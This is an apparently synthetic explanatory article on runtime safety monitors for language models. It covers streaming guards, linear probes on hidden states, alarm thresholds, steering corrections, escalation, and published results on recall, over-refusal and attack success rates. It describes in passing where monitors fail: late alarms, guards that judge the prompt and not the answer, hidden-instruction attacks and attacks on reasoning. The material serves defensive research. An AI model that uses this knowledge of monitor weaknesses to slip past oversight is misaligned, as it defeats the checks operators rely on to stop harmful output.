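# Runtime monitoring and steering of language model outputs: detection, internal correction and escalation

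## What a runtime monitoring and steering layer does

A runtime monitoring and steering layer is software that checks a language model's answer as the model writes it and can intervene before the answer is complete. One part, the monitor, scores the unfinished answer for risk and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. Other parts respond to the alarm by changing the course of the answer, sending it to a stronger checker, or handing the case to another model or a person. Developers use these layers mainly against requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making weapons. Researchers have also tried them on offensive language and mistakes in mathematics.

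### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next probabilities from the longer text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks "all", and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The full reply doesn't exist in advance, so halfway through generation, a monitor has the request, the text so far, and any numbers the model has computed.

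Those numbers include the hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Transformers, the standard design for large language models, typically stack 12 to 96 layers or more, according to the chapter on transformers in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Each layer takes the token's list from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and outputs a list of the same length (512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer, far more in current models). The model turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. Hidden states are ordinarily "used, then discarded", as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it, but a small classifier called a probe can read them before that.

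A hidden state carries context only from the left. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could mean the chicken (too tired) or the road (too wide), and Jurafsky and Martin note that the hidden state for "it" may carry something of both. Monitoring a half-written answer is difficult for the same reason, since the rest of the answer can change the meaning of what has been written so far.

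### Why the check cannot wait for the end

Many services stream their answers, showing the beginning while the model is still producing the rest, so that users don't have to wait for the whole text. This makes checking harder. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, a guide for programmers, warns that partial answers may be more difficult to evaluate, and the moderation scores that OpenAI offers alongside a generated answer arrive only once the answer is complete. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, developers can either hold the answer until every check has finished, which makes the user wait, or stream it and accept that rule-breaking text may appear briefly before a check catches it.

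Holding output in a short buffer provides most of the safety benefit with a small loss of speed. In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the software holds back each sentence until a separate classifier has approved it. The model writes the next sentence in the meantime, so the user waits mainly for the first one.

A buffer does not resolve ambiguity, though. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that opens with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A classifier that stops the answer at those words will interrupt some legitimate chemistry lessons, and one that waits for certainty may let part of the procedure through. Streaming therefore adds two timing errors to the usual classification errors. The monitor can stop an answer that would have stayed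 safe, or stop an unsafe one after the user has read the unsafe part.

### One request, from score to hand-over

Suppose a pharmacy runs an assistant on its website. A man writes that his mother, who has dementia, keeps spitting out her sleeping tablets, and asks how to get her to take them. (The request and scores are invented.) The pharmacy's layer scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for risk, holds it in a buffer, and raises an alarm at 0.70.

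The answer opens by suggesting that he ask the doctor about a liquid form, and the monitor scores this at 0.10. The next sentence mentions crushing tablets into yoghurt, which some doctors would approve for some drugs, and the score rises to 0.45. Then the model writes that an extra tablet would help her sleep through the evening, and the score reaches 0.82. This step consists only of scoring the text so far. A monitor can score dangerous advice too low, or harmless text too high because of its vocabulary. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that block at the word "overdose" in a passage about preventing one.

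A monitor needs a threshold to decide when a score should raise an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies about the simplest possible rule, which applies one fixed threshold at every step. Its score measures safety, so lower is worse. The monitor is in alarm at step t if s_k < λ for any k up to t, where s_k is the score at step k and λ is the threshold. The alarm stays on once raised, so one stray low score is enough to flag a long and otherwise harmless answer. In the pharmacy example, where higher is worse, a threshold of 0.90 would have missed the extra tablet, while one of 0.40 would have intervened at the yoghurt, perhaps needlessly.

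The layer now tries an internal correction, which uses the same model. The software drops the sentence about the extra tablet, which the man has not seen, and restarts from the last approved one. It may add a few words of guidance to the text or alter the hidden states directly, which is called steering. *BarrierSteer* (2026) points out that detection identifies an unsafe state but not the way to a safer continuation. The layer's designer has to decide how strong the correction should be and how many attempts to allow. If the correction is too weak, it may leave the same bad advice in milder words, with a score that is now below the threshold. A correction that is too strong, or that follows a false alarm, can spoil a useful answer. Here the new sentence warns against extra tablets "except on bad nights" and scores 0.74.

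The score is still above the threshold, so the layer escalates to a larger, slower classifier, which reads the request and the whole draft and either confirms or overturns the alarm. This classifier may clear a dangerous answer or confirm a false alarm. It receives only what the monitor flags, so it cannot catch harm the monitor missed. In this case it confirms the alarm.

The last step is external routing, in which the layer takes the case away from the model that was answering. The layer can refuse the request, hand it to a different model (a fallback), or pass it to a person. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist on duty receives the request, the draft and the reason for the alarm, then tells the man not to exceed the dose and to ask the doctor about a different drug. Both errors are still possible. A hurried pharmacist or a weaker fallback model could approve the bad advice. The layer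 might also send an ordinary question to the pharmacist, making the user wait an hour for an answer that the assistant had right the first time.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 answers in a month, and staff later read them all and judge 100 harmful. That share is probably far too high for a real pharmacy, but it keeps the numbers easy to read.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Total |
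|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alarm | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Monitor stayed silent | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Schirmer and colleagues call these two quantities power and false alarm rate. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the monitor flags, 179 out of 10,000, or 1.79%. More than half of the alarms in the table are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

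Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request. A false alarm does not always lead to it. If the second check clears 79 of the 99 false alarms and the layer refuses the other 20, it over-refuses 20 out of 9,900 harmless requests, or about 0.2%. The users whose 79 requests were cleared notice at most a pause, unless a correction has already changed their answers. Over-refusal can also happen without an alarm, when the model itself refuses a reasonable question.

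Published reports do not always distinguish these quantities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an Anthropic system in which a probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The paper reports a "flag rate" of 0.05%, meaning the share of queries refused. The flag rate in the sense used above is about 5.5%, the share of traffic the probe alone flagged. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, although the paper measured it on all production traffic. The two rates differ little if nearly all traffic is harmless, but only the paper's includes correct refusals of real attacks.

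Recall can overstate how much a monitor contributes. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points out that catching a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. A monitor can therefore have high recall on a test set of obviously harmful requests and add very little in practice.

### What training, prompt filters and logs leave uncovered

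Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a runtime layer adds a separate check for when a model fails to refuse. The usual reason for adding one, given by Schirmer and colleagues, is that neither training nor testing before release can cover every prompt that users will write. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, go further and claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, offers no safeguards once the model is in use. That is an overstatement, because a trained refusal is itself a safeguard that operates every time a user asks for something harmful.

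Anthropic concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers have responded with "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment so that one failure does less damage. This helps to the extent that the safeguards fail on different cases. Karne's results suggest that they may not, because the monitors in those tests did worst on the requests that the model was willing to answer.

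Filtering prompts takes less computation than monitoring answers, and it can stop a request before the model responds. But a filter has to predict what the answer will be. Lenin and colleagues list ways in which an acceptable-looking request can lead to a harmful answer: a conversation that escalates over many turns, a role-play that drifts, or a web page with hidden instructions that the model reads. A filter can also block requests unnecessarily. A request for arson techniques looks harmful, but the model may refuse it or explain how investigators establish the cause of a fire, and neither answer needs blocking. Most runtime monitors still use the prompt as context, since the same sentence can be innocent after one question and dangerous after another.

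Someone reviewing logs afterwards sees the complete exchange, has no deadline of a few milliseconds, and can look for patterns across many conversations, but the user has already read the answer. Reviewing logs of streamed chats can improve later versions of the monitor. In the pharmacy case, it could have supplied the labels in the table above, but it would not have prevented the extra tablet from appearing on the screen.

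### A design pattern, usually built in parts

The full sequence of score, alarm, correction, second check and hand-over is a design pattern. Published systems usually implement parts of it.

Many monitoring layers only detect problems. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels the prompt and then each new token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, and the surrounding software decides whether to interrupt. HaloGuard also supplies only a signal, which the application can use to stop the stream, replace the rest of the answer or send it for review. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) can also intervene. It runs alongside the model, checks each step of its reasoning and halts generation when a step fails.

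Other systems add a second check but no correction. In FreoStream, an alarm on a token triggers a slower classifier that predicts how the text might continue, and the system blocks the answer only if both checks flag it as unsafe. Anthropic's probe and classifier form a similar cascade at production scale. Cunningham and colleagues mention, as future work, feeding the classifier's signals into the model's choice of tokens.

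Correction appears mostly in research on open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Karnik and Bansal link a monitor to steering in five such models. Their method shifts the hidden state slightly when the monitor predicts an unsafe outcome and otherwise leaves it alone. In their example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters plays a doctor whose patient mentions self-harm. With steering, the model asks the patient why instead of giving dangerous advice. Karnik and Bansal mention halting and human review as simpler responses to an alarm, not as next steps when steering fails.

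*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes software that corrects errors in mathematical reasoning, not safety failures. When a check fails, the software interrupts the model, discards everything after the faulty step, appends a line such as "Let me redo that step" and lets the model continue. It makes a limited number of corrections, and after that it leaves further failures uncorrected. That may be acceptable for a wrong sum, but a safety layer needs somewhere to send the case once it reaches the limit.

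The order of the steps is also open. Schirmer and colleagues list halting, a stronger verifier and human review as possible responses to an alarm, without ranking them. The pharmacy corrected first and escalated second, which saves calls to the expensive classifier but alters some answers that were fine. Escalating first would leave those answers untouched but lengthen the pause after every alarm. With 99 false alarms for every 80 real ones, as in the table, neither order is clearly better.

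## Detecting risk in the text as it is generated

A text monitor reads the user's request and whatever the model has written so far. It doesn't need access to the model's hidden states, so a company can use one with a model it rents from someone else. Most recent text monitors are streaming guardrails, or guards. These are separate classifiers, usually small language models, that judge an answer piece by piece. Guards differ mainly in how large each piece is and what they predict from it.

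### How much text to judge at once

Checking text in small pieces allows an early alarm, but the pieces often break off in the middle of a thought. The table compares four units for a 160-token answer, the average length in the SentGuard tests by Yu and colleagues.

| Unit | When a verdict can arrive | What the guard has to go on | Work for a 160-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | After every token | The text so far, often ending mid-phrase | 160 small updates |
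| Sentence | After about 10 tokens | The text so far, ending at a punctuation mark | 16 calls |
| Reasoning step | After a paragraph, or 512 tokens at most | A full step of the argument and all earlier steps | One or a few calls to a large model |
| Whole response | After the last token | Everything | 1 call |

The amount of computation a guard uses depends more on how many tokens it processes than on how often it is called. A token-level guard keeps its internal state from one token to the next, so it processes only the new token. A guard built for whole answers must reprocess all the text so far at each check. If it checks a 320-token answer every 32 tokens, it makes ten calls and processes 1,760 tokens in all. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulated this arrangement with the full-response version of its guard. That version's running time grew much faster with answer length than the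 token-level version's, which grew roughly linearly.

When a guard checks many answers at once, the delay before each score arrives is longer than the average processing time per token. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0, a token-level guard with 0.8 billion parameters, takes an average of 0.37 milliseconds per token when one Nvidia H100 chip checks 64 answers at once. That average is the 23.7 milliseconds the chip takes to return all 64 scores together, divided by 64. The guard can therefore keep up with a model that writes up to about 42 tokens a second in each answer. Better-optimised software would probably shorten the delay.

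SentGuard avoids most of the delay from its checks by checking each sentence while the model writes the next. A check takes 36 milliseconds. A model writing 160 tokens a second needs 62.5 milliseconds for the next ten tokens, so each check finishes in time, and only the last one adds to the wait. Pausing the model for all 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the checks start to fall behind the model, and the total delay rises to just over 100 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying finished answers, which leaves out queues and network delays.

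SentGuard's software splits text at commas as well as full stops, so its "sentences" can be shorter than ordinary ones. It makes no exception for decimals or abbreviations, and would split "2.5 mg" after the "2.".

Waiting for the whole answer improves accuracy only slightly. Researchers usually report accuracy as F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over seven English test sets, the largest full-response Qwen3Guard scores 83.9 and the token-level version of the same size scores 81.1. But these averages combine easy cases with those that are hard for a streaming guard, in which the beginning of an answer does not settle how it will end.

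### One opening, several endings

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has written "Doubling the dose would". The sentence could continue "be dangerous" or "help her sleep". If 30 out of 100 likely continuations are harmful, blocking the text here is wrong 70 times and allowing it is wrong 30 times. Better training cannot remove this error, because the text so far is identical in all 100 cases. The guard can wait for more words or output the 30% as a score and leave the decision to a calibrated threshold. In either case, its developers first have to decide how to label unfinished sentences in the training data.

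One option is to label a token as unsafe only if the text is already harmful by that point. Stream Qwen3Guard, the token-level version, follows this rule. It is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer. One head classifies the user's request at its final token, and the other classifies the answer at every token. Each head gives probabilities for the level of risk (safe, controversial or unsafe) and for the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The heads read the guard's own hidden states, not those of the model that writes the answer. The guard flags an answer only after the head rates two tokens in a row as controversial or unsafe, to avoid alarms over a single stray token.

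Most safety datasets label whole answers, so the Qwen team had to find where each harmful answer became harmful. For every prefix of such an answer, they had several language models complete the text and ran the full-response guard on the results. They flagged the prefix if the guard rated at least 85% of the completions controversial or unsafe. This test alone would flag some harmless prefixes, because a model given a harmful request may answer it harmfully whatever the first few words are. The team therefore also had a much larger model judge the prefix, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token to fail both tests marks the boundary. Earlier tokens are labelled safe, and later ones take the label of the whole answer.

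HaloGuard 2.0 uses a similar boundary, the onset, which Lenin and colleagues define as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer opens with a refusal and then gives the procedure anyway, the onset is the start of the procedure. For part of the training data, Lenin and colleagues generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the onset was. When a training answer turns from safe to harmful, mistakes within 16 tokens of the onset count three to five times as much as other mistakes. This trains the guard to judge when to flag an answer as well as whether to. In use, the guard flags an answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. The single-token threshold lets it catch a harmful answer that is only one token long.

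Both guards learn to treat text as safe until the harm is on the page. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a guard called StreamGuard to forecast the harm instead. Its target is the average harmfulness of the ways in which the text might continue:

V(prompt, prefix) = E[ O(prompt, prefix + continuation) ]

Here O is a score from 0 to 1 that a safety classifier gives to a finished answer, and E is the average over likely continuations. There are too many continuations to list, so Kavumba and colleagues sample 16 for each prefix, four from each of four open models, and average their scores. If 12 of the 16 score 1 and the others 0, the training target is 0.75. This sampling happens only during training. In use, StreamGuard makes one prediction per new token, which takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds depending on the version. An opening such as "To build a bomb,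 first you must" contains no usable instructions, so a boundary guard may pass it. StreamGuard should give it a high score if most continuations would include such instructions.

The forecast depends on which models write the continuations. A model that usually refuses will make an opening look safer than a compliant model would, and the model being protected may not behave like either of them.

FreoStream looks ahead only after its first check raises an alarm, and it blocks anything only if a second check confirms that alarm. The first check uses the smallest Stream Qwen3Guard. The second, the verifier, uses the same network with a small set of extra weights. It summarizes how the answer will probably continue, then reasons about the summary and the text so far before giving a verdict. To train the verifier, Wang and colleagues cut answers off at random points and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write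 the summaries and the reasoning. They used another commercial model to compare each summary with the real continuation and discarded the poor matches.

The verifier reduced over-refusal. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests answered by GPT-4o, the average over-refusal rate fell from 28.4% with the original guard to 7.2% with FreoStream. With answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, it fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. Because the verifier can only cancel alarms, it can let more attacks through, but the increase was small. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 12.0% without the verifier and 12.5% with it.

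Overall, FreoStream also let fewer attacks through than the original guard, which had an attack success rate of 17.2%. This improvement came from retraining the fast guard. Wang and colleagues computed two directions for adjusting its weights, one from the reasoning data and one from ordinary token labels, and kept only the part of the first that lay along the second. That part therefore points the same way as ordinary safety training, and the reasoning data mainly changed the size of each adjustment. Much of the gain may come just from extra training on labelled tokens.

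The verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, and the protected model keeps writing in the meantime. Wang and colleagues report a total running time close to that of the original guard, but this doesn't measure how much harmful text a user could read between the first flag and the block. To prevent users from reading any of it, an operator would have to hold the text back while the verifier works, and users would then notice every false alarm as a pause.

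### How early the alarms come

To test how promptly Stream Qwen3Guard raises an alarm, the Qwen team asked people to mark the earliest sentence at which an answer became unsafe or controversial. They marked sentences because they could not agree reliably on single tokens. The team dropped answers on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 813 ordinary answers and 569 that included the model's reasoning. Stream Qwen3Guard's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of the ordinary answers. In about 67% of the answers with reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens.

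Kavumba and colleagues reused the 813 ordinary answers with a looser rule that counts an alarm as on time if it comes before the marked sentence ends. The largest StreamGuard was on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5%, and missing an alarm in 4.9%. Stream Qwen3Guard at the same size was on time in 89.9%, late in 2.2%, and missing an alarm in 7.9%. Counting late alarms, forecasting raised recall from 92.1% to 95.1%. To measure false alarms, they used XSTest, a collection of requests that sound dangerous but mostly are not. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of the harmless answers and Stream Qwen3Guard 4.6%.

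The way StreamGuard combines its 16 continuations changes this balance. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the worst continuation instead of the average, 95.1% of alarms were on time, but the false-positive rate rose to 6.8%. Training on the mildest continuation lowered the false-positive rate to 4.1% and the share of on-time alarms to 82.5%. The choice of models mattered about as much. The share of on-time alarms was 93.8% with continuations from a single Llama model and 85.9% with those from a single Qwen model.

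These results provide little evidence about ambiguous openings, because the harmful sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 answers and the set contains no safe answers. A guard that raised an alarm at the first token of every answer would get a 100% on-time score. The XSTest figures show that StreamGuard does not flag everything, but they come from different answers. Whether its forecast helps with an answer that turns harmful halfway through remains largely untested.

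Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard on five sets of answers, including one of their own that contains models' reasoning. On average, it flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within two of its short sentences, and it flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. This false-positive rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest, which contains many adversarial requests, to 15.2% on SafeRLHF, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences, while Stream Qwen3Guard caught 52.8% with a similar false-positive rate of 4.0%.

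Most of that lead seems to come from training on unfinished answers. Yu and colleagues cut each training answer at several points, with more cuts around the place where harm first appears. When they trained the same model on complete answers only, it caught 61.3% within two sentences. Model size made almost no difference on their own test set, where versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters performed about equally well.

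Two SentGuard sentences are about 20 tokens, which is rarely enough for usable instructions. An alarm that early must be based largely on the request and on whether the answer opens like a refusal or like compliance. Those cues are often enough, since "I can't help with that" and "Sure, here's how" differ from the first word. But the measure counts from the start of the answer rather than from the start of the harm, so a guard can score well by guessing from the opening, and it could do much of that guessing from the request alone.

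### Guards that judge the prompt instead of the answer

Lenin and colleagues found that their first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had learned to rely on the request, which it received as context, like the larger classifiers that read prompt and response together. About 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could predict most of the labels from the request and seldom had to find the point at which an answer turned harmful.

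A test on 332 matched pairs exposed the problem. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. A guard handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful answer. The first version did so for 13.9% of pairs, flagged both answers in 45.8%, and flagged neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, a mistake that a guard actually judging the answers would sometimes make. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

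Some common test sets did not reveal this weakness. The first version scored an F1 of 91.6 on HarmBench, a collection of answers to harmful requests, and 71.7 on SafeRLHF, beating every other guard in the comparison on both. It scored 68.0 on XSTest and 58.9 on WildGuardTest, where most of the answers are safe replies to requests that sound harmful. A buyer who looked only at HarmBench would have picked a guard that could barely tell a safe answer from a harmful one to the same question.

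Lenin and colleagues first relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. False positives halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then generated 106,043 new answers, pairing each safe answer with a harmful one written by the same model for the same prompt. About half of the harmful answers begin safely. They trained a copy of the guard on these answers, averaged its weights with the guard's, and released the result.

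Across six test sets, the released guard's average F1 is 83.6, up from 72.8. Recall rose from 69.8% to 80.5%, and the false-positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Lenin and colleagues based the new training answers partly on the first version's mistakes on the same six test sets and also chose the alarm thresholds on those sets. When they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, F1 was still 83.3, but that check doesn't test the effect of the training answers. Even after the correction, the guard misses 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

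Averaging the weights also undid part of the repair. In an earlier round of the same experiment, recall on answers that turn harmful partway was 72.6% for the corrected copy alone and 47.6% for the average of the two, but the average had the better overall F1, 81.0 against 76.3. Lenin and colleagues released the version that does better on the standard tests and suggest that operators who care most about catching harm early may prefer a mix closer to the corrected copy.

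Matched pairs can also give misleading scores. In one early attempt, different language models wrote the safe and harmful answers in each pair. The guard's score on held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on the six test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. A matched-pair test should therefore use the same writer, human or machine, for both answers.

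### Checking a model's reasoning step by step

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text is difficult for harmful-content guards to classify. A model may discuss a dangerous request for several hundred tokens before declining it, which poses the same problem as an ambiguous opening but for longer. HaloGuard's training data included no reasoning text. Reasoning can also go wrong without being harmful in the usual sense, either through a mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it.

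*Beyond Content Safety* describes a monitor for faults of this second kind. The paper distinguishes six types of error and illustrates them with a school arithmetic problem in which a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The correct total for the two months is 72.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Takes "half as many" to mean twice as many, and gets 144 |
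| Logical fallacy | Argues that because sales halved in May, the total halves too, and gets 24 |
| Calculation error | Adds 48 and 24 and gets 62 |
| Reasoning loop | Keeps rechecking that half of 48 is 24 and never moves on |
| Goal deviation | Drifts into the history of the paper clip |
| Premature conclusion | Gives 96 with no working |

Three doctoral students applied these error types to 2,429 chains of reasoning, some with natural mistakes and some produced under attack. They agreed closely on where each chain first went wrong and how, and none chose "other". Natural mistakes were mostly fallacies and miscalculations. Each of the four attacks produced a more distinctive pattern, and under one, 91.7% of the errors were goal deviations. A sudden rise in one unusual error type could therefore warn an operator of an attack.

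The monitor is an ordinary large language model with a long prompt that defines the six types. The software splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines, or after 512 tokens if there is no blank line. For each new step, the monitor receives the problem and all the reasoning so far. It returns a verdict, the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. If it finds an error, the software halts the model being monitored. The monitor is instructed to judge only the newest step and to ignore tentative remarks such as "Maybe X is true", since a guess becomes an error only when the model asserts it. This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous prefix in reasoning, because a model often considers a wrong idea before rejecting it.

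On 600 chains that contained an error, the monitor found the first faulty step in 92% of cases and named the right type of error in 87%. The best of four existing checkers, a model trained to score steps in mathematics, found the faulty step in 74%. Because every chain contained an error, this test could not measure false alarms. In a separate test closer to real use, about 98% of valid chains ran without interruption. With the monitor running, attacks that try to change the model's conclusion succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, and attacks that try to make it reason endlessly lengthened its reasoning by at most 29%.

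This approach calls a second large model, the monitor, at every step. Each call includes all the earlier steps, so for 20 steps of equal length, the monitor reads 210 steps' worth of text unless the provider stores what it has already processed. The monitor also writes out a verdict each time. The main test used Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial Google model much larger than a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. Running the monitor in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. It keeps the delay in reporting an error to about one step only if each verdict arrives before the monitored model finishes the next step. Otherwise, that model builds further steps on an error that the monitor hasn't yet reported.

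The monitor also needs to see the reasoning as the model writes it. Open models and some commercial services allow this, but other services return only a summary or the final answer, so an outside company cannot use the monitor with them.

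## Detecting risk in the model's internal activations

A company that runs its own model can monitor the model's hidden states with a probe, in addition to monitoring the text. Running a probe takes far less compute than running a text guard, because the protected model has already processed the text. But each probe works only with the model it was built for, and it can easily learn the wrong thing from its training data.

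### The linear probe

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. The version that Cunningham and colleagues use in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the probability that an exchange is harmful, judging from its first t tokens:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of numbers in the hidden states at token t, and W is a list of weights of the same length. Wᵀψ_t is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Adding a fixed number, the bias b, gives the logit. The logit can be any number, so the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to predict the labels as well as possible.

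Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has weights of (1.5, 0.4, −0.2) and a bias of −1.5. The logit is 3 − 0.4 − 0.1 − 1.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. A real probe does the same calculation with many more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues join the hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model.

The sum takes little compute even with all layers included. In their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the open model Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each. One multiplication and one addition per number makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

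Operation counts leave out the work of sending hidden states to the probe while the model runs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how much this slowed the model, using a somewhat larger probe at the company Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, the model's output slowed by 0.6%, though the probe ran on its own extra graphics processor.

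### Why one high score should not raise an alarm

A probe produces a score at every token, and a few of those scores will be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of the last 16 tokens during training. The table shows the effect on two invented passages, with a window of only 4 tokens to keep the example short and an alarm whenever the score passes 0. Passage A gives advice on avoiding an overdose, and the word "overdose" causes a spike at token 4. Passage B turns harmful at token 3.

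| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: logit | −4 | −4 | −3 | 6 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| A: average of last 4 | | | | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −3.8 |
| A: running average | −4.0 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| B: logit | −4 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B: average of last 4 | | | | −1.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| B: running average | −4.0 | −3.8 | −2.6 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

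The raw logits would raise a false alarm in passage A, but neither average would. Both averages still flag passage B, though at token 5 or 6 instead of token 3. Longer windows increase this delay. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe did best with a window of about 16 tokens and worse with much shorter or longer ones.

In deployment they replace the window with a running average:

m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1)

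Here z_t is the newest logit, m_(t−1) is the previous average, and α is the weight on the newest logit (0.25 in the table). Older scores fade gradually instead of dropping out after 16 tokens. The change is for convenience, since the software has to store only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### Learning from labels for whole exchanges

The labels in Anthropic's training data apply to whole exchanges, so ambiguous openings are again a problem. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, that paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. Training that counts every token equally would push the paragraph's score towards 0.5.

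The developers of Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard dealt with this by locating the point in each answer where the harm begins. Cunningham and colleagues keep the coarse labels and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and z̄_t is the averaged logit at token t. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The weights w_t add up to 1 and increase with the score, and the temperature τ controls how steeply. When τ is close to zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

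Suppose a harmful exchange has four averaged logits, −4, −4, −4 and 3. The three low-scoring tokens share 0.3% of the weight. The loss is 0.06, compared with 3.03 if the weights were equal, so training does almost nothing to raise the early scores. The probe can score the opening as harmless and still have a low loss because it detects the harm at the end.

If the same four logits came from a harmless exchange, the loss would be 3.04, compared with 0.78 under equal weights, because nearly all the weight falls on the single false alarm. This suits a streaming monitor, where one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

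Alfano and colleagues use a close variant of this loss with finer labels. A language model divides each training conversation into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and separate calls to a language model then label each chunk. A harmful request and the refusal that follows can therefore have different labels. The probe also carries a small memory from token to token, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current hidden state.

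This probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in a test on computer hacking, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text rather than the activations, detected 72.7%. The comparison probably favours the probe, because it was trained on over a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test. That procedure leaves a chunk unlabelled when its questions lead to conflicting verdicts, so the score excludes the hardest cases.

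### What the probe adds to a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each version's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

The probe trained with neither averaging nor the weighted loss missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Training on the highest score so far, which matches how a streaming alarm works, did worse. One likely reason is that the probe then learns from only one token at each training step.

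The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used hidden states from every layer, and it rose as the probe used fewer layers. The full probe beat the smaller of Anthropic's two text classifiers and almost matched the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack success rates may be too low, since the test counts an attack as stopped if the probe raises an alarm at any point, even after some of the harmful text has appeared.

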